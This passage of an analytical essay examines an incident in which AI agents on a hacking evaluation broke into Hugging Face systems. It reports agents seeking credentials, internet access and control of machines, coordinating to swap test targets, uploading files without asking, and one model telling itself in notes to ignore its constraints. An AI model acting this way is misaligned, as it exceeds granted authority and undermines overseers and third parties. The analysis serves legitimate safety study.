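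OpenAI's findings support the first two steps, since its training rewarded cheating and cheating became more common. The third is more speculative, and Acemoglu says nobody can know for sure because the models are so opaque. His description of such models as a brittle house of cards seems wrong for this case. The agents divided up work, kept shared records and pursued a plan for days, so their skills held up well outside the conditions OpenAI had intended. On Mikulik's two axes, this was the failure in which ability survives. Specialization may not be enough of a remedy, because a model built only for hacking tests could still learn to cheat on them. Acemoglu's comparison with brakes does fit the evidence that the agents had only weak limits on the means they could use.

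Another explanation is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Agents with different ExploitGym tasks did go after login details, internet access and control of other people's computers, though no one had asked them to. Of the 100 sampled agents, 66 expressed an interest in shared infrastructure or login details.

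But the agents' goals weren't very different. They were all trying to pass the same test, and nearly all were copies of one model. That model's training had also directly rewarded out-of-bounds probing, and habits learned from those rewards could explain the attack even if the thesis were false. The incident therefore gives little support to the strong version of the thesis, which arguments for catastrophe need. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, written a month earlier, argues that no leading defence establishes that version. The reader on Redwood Research's blog similarly called the path from score-seeking to a takeover a coherent threat model that the incident doesn't establish.

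The incident better supports the weaker claim that capable agents will sometimes seek power as a means to an ordinary task. One of the main coordinators on the message board hoped to use Hugging Face's systems to swap the test's target programs for easier ones. It seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection between those systems and the programs, although its run may simply have ended. This suggests that it valued access for its usefulness.

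One might describe this as misjudged power-seeking, since the agents overestimated what access would do for them and acquired far more than they could use. On this view, better reasoners should make fewer pointless attacks. But they would also recognize when access was useful. If Hugging Face had hosted the scorer, the same attack would have been a sound way to get a pass, and only a limit on the means it was allowed to use would have given an agent a reason to refuse.

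### Where developers file it

Developers usually treat what a model can do and what it tends to do as separate subjects. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 has separate chapters on alignment, reward hacking, and tests against capability thresholds.

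OpenAI divided the lessons of the Hugging Face incident in the same way. Its technical report has a chapter of security lessons, about the models' growing capabilities, and a chapter of alignment lessons, about reward hacking, persistence and communication between agents. The news site CyberScoop summarized the report as concluding that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The share of ExploitGym tasks a model solves measures its capability, and OpenAI's new test uses the same tasks to measure how often the model attacks things it shouldn't.

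In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and published six reports of cases found during training or evaluation. *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (ABC News, 2026) describes two of them. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet to obtain a citation, without asking the user. This looks like a smaller version of the Hugging Face incident, since the agent did something unauthorized because it helped with the task. In the other, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints, and told itself to be free of the roles that bind other chatbots. Too much persistence is a less obvious explanation for this case, unless the constraints were obstructing some task. An industry analyst told the Associated Press, which wrote the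 story, that the new process was a step in the right direction but remained internal and voluntary.

Persistence is hard to classify as either a capability or a safety property. OpenAI considers it crucial for complex tasks and trained the internal research model to be more persistent. It also acknowledges that people sometimes want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. A skilled system can also misbehave. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that OpenAI had just disclosed alignment problems in another internal model, which had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős.

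Persistence is a propensity under Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' definition, because an agent can have too much of it. But how much is too much depends on the task. Refusing to give up on a hard proof is what the user wants, while the same refusal on a broken hacking test led to a break-in. Developers could reduce persistence on all tasks, which would make agents less useful, or they could leave it alone and strengthen the limits on what an agent may do to complete a task. The effect of OpenAI's commercial system prompt gives some hope that the second approach can work. There would be more reason for hope if the models solved as many of the solvable tasks with that prompt as without it.

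Overreach is also harder to block than a dangerous ability. OpenAI's commercial products include systems meant to block dangerous cybersecurity tasks before they reach a model, so the company can withhold hacking ability from customers and still sell the model's other abilities. But an agent may exceed its authority on any task that is difficult for it. The agent that took control of a machine during training, for example, had only been asked to post on a social media site.
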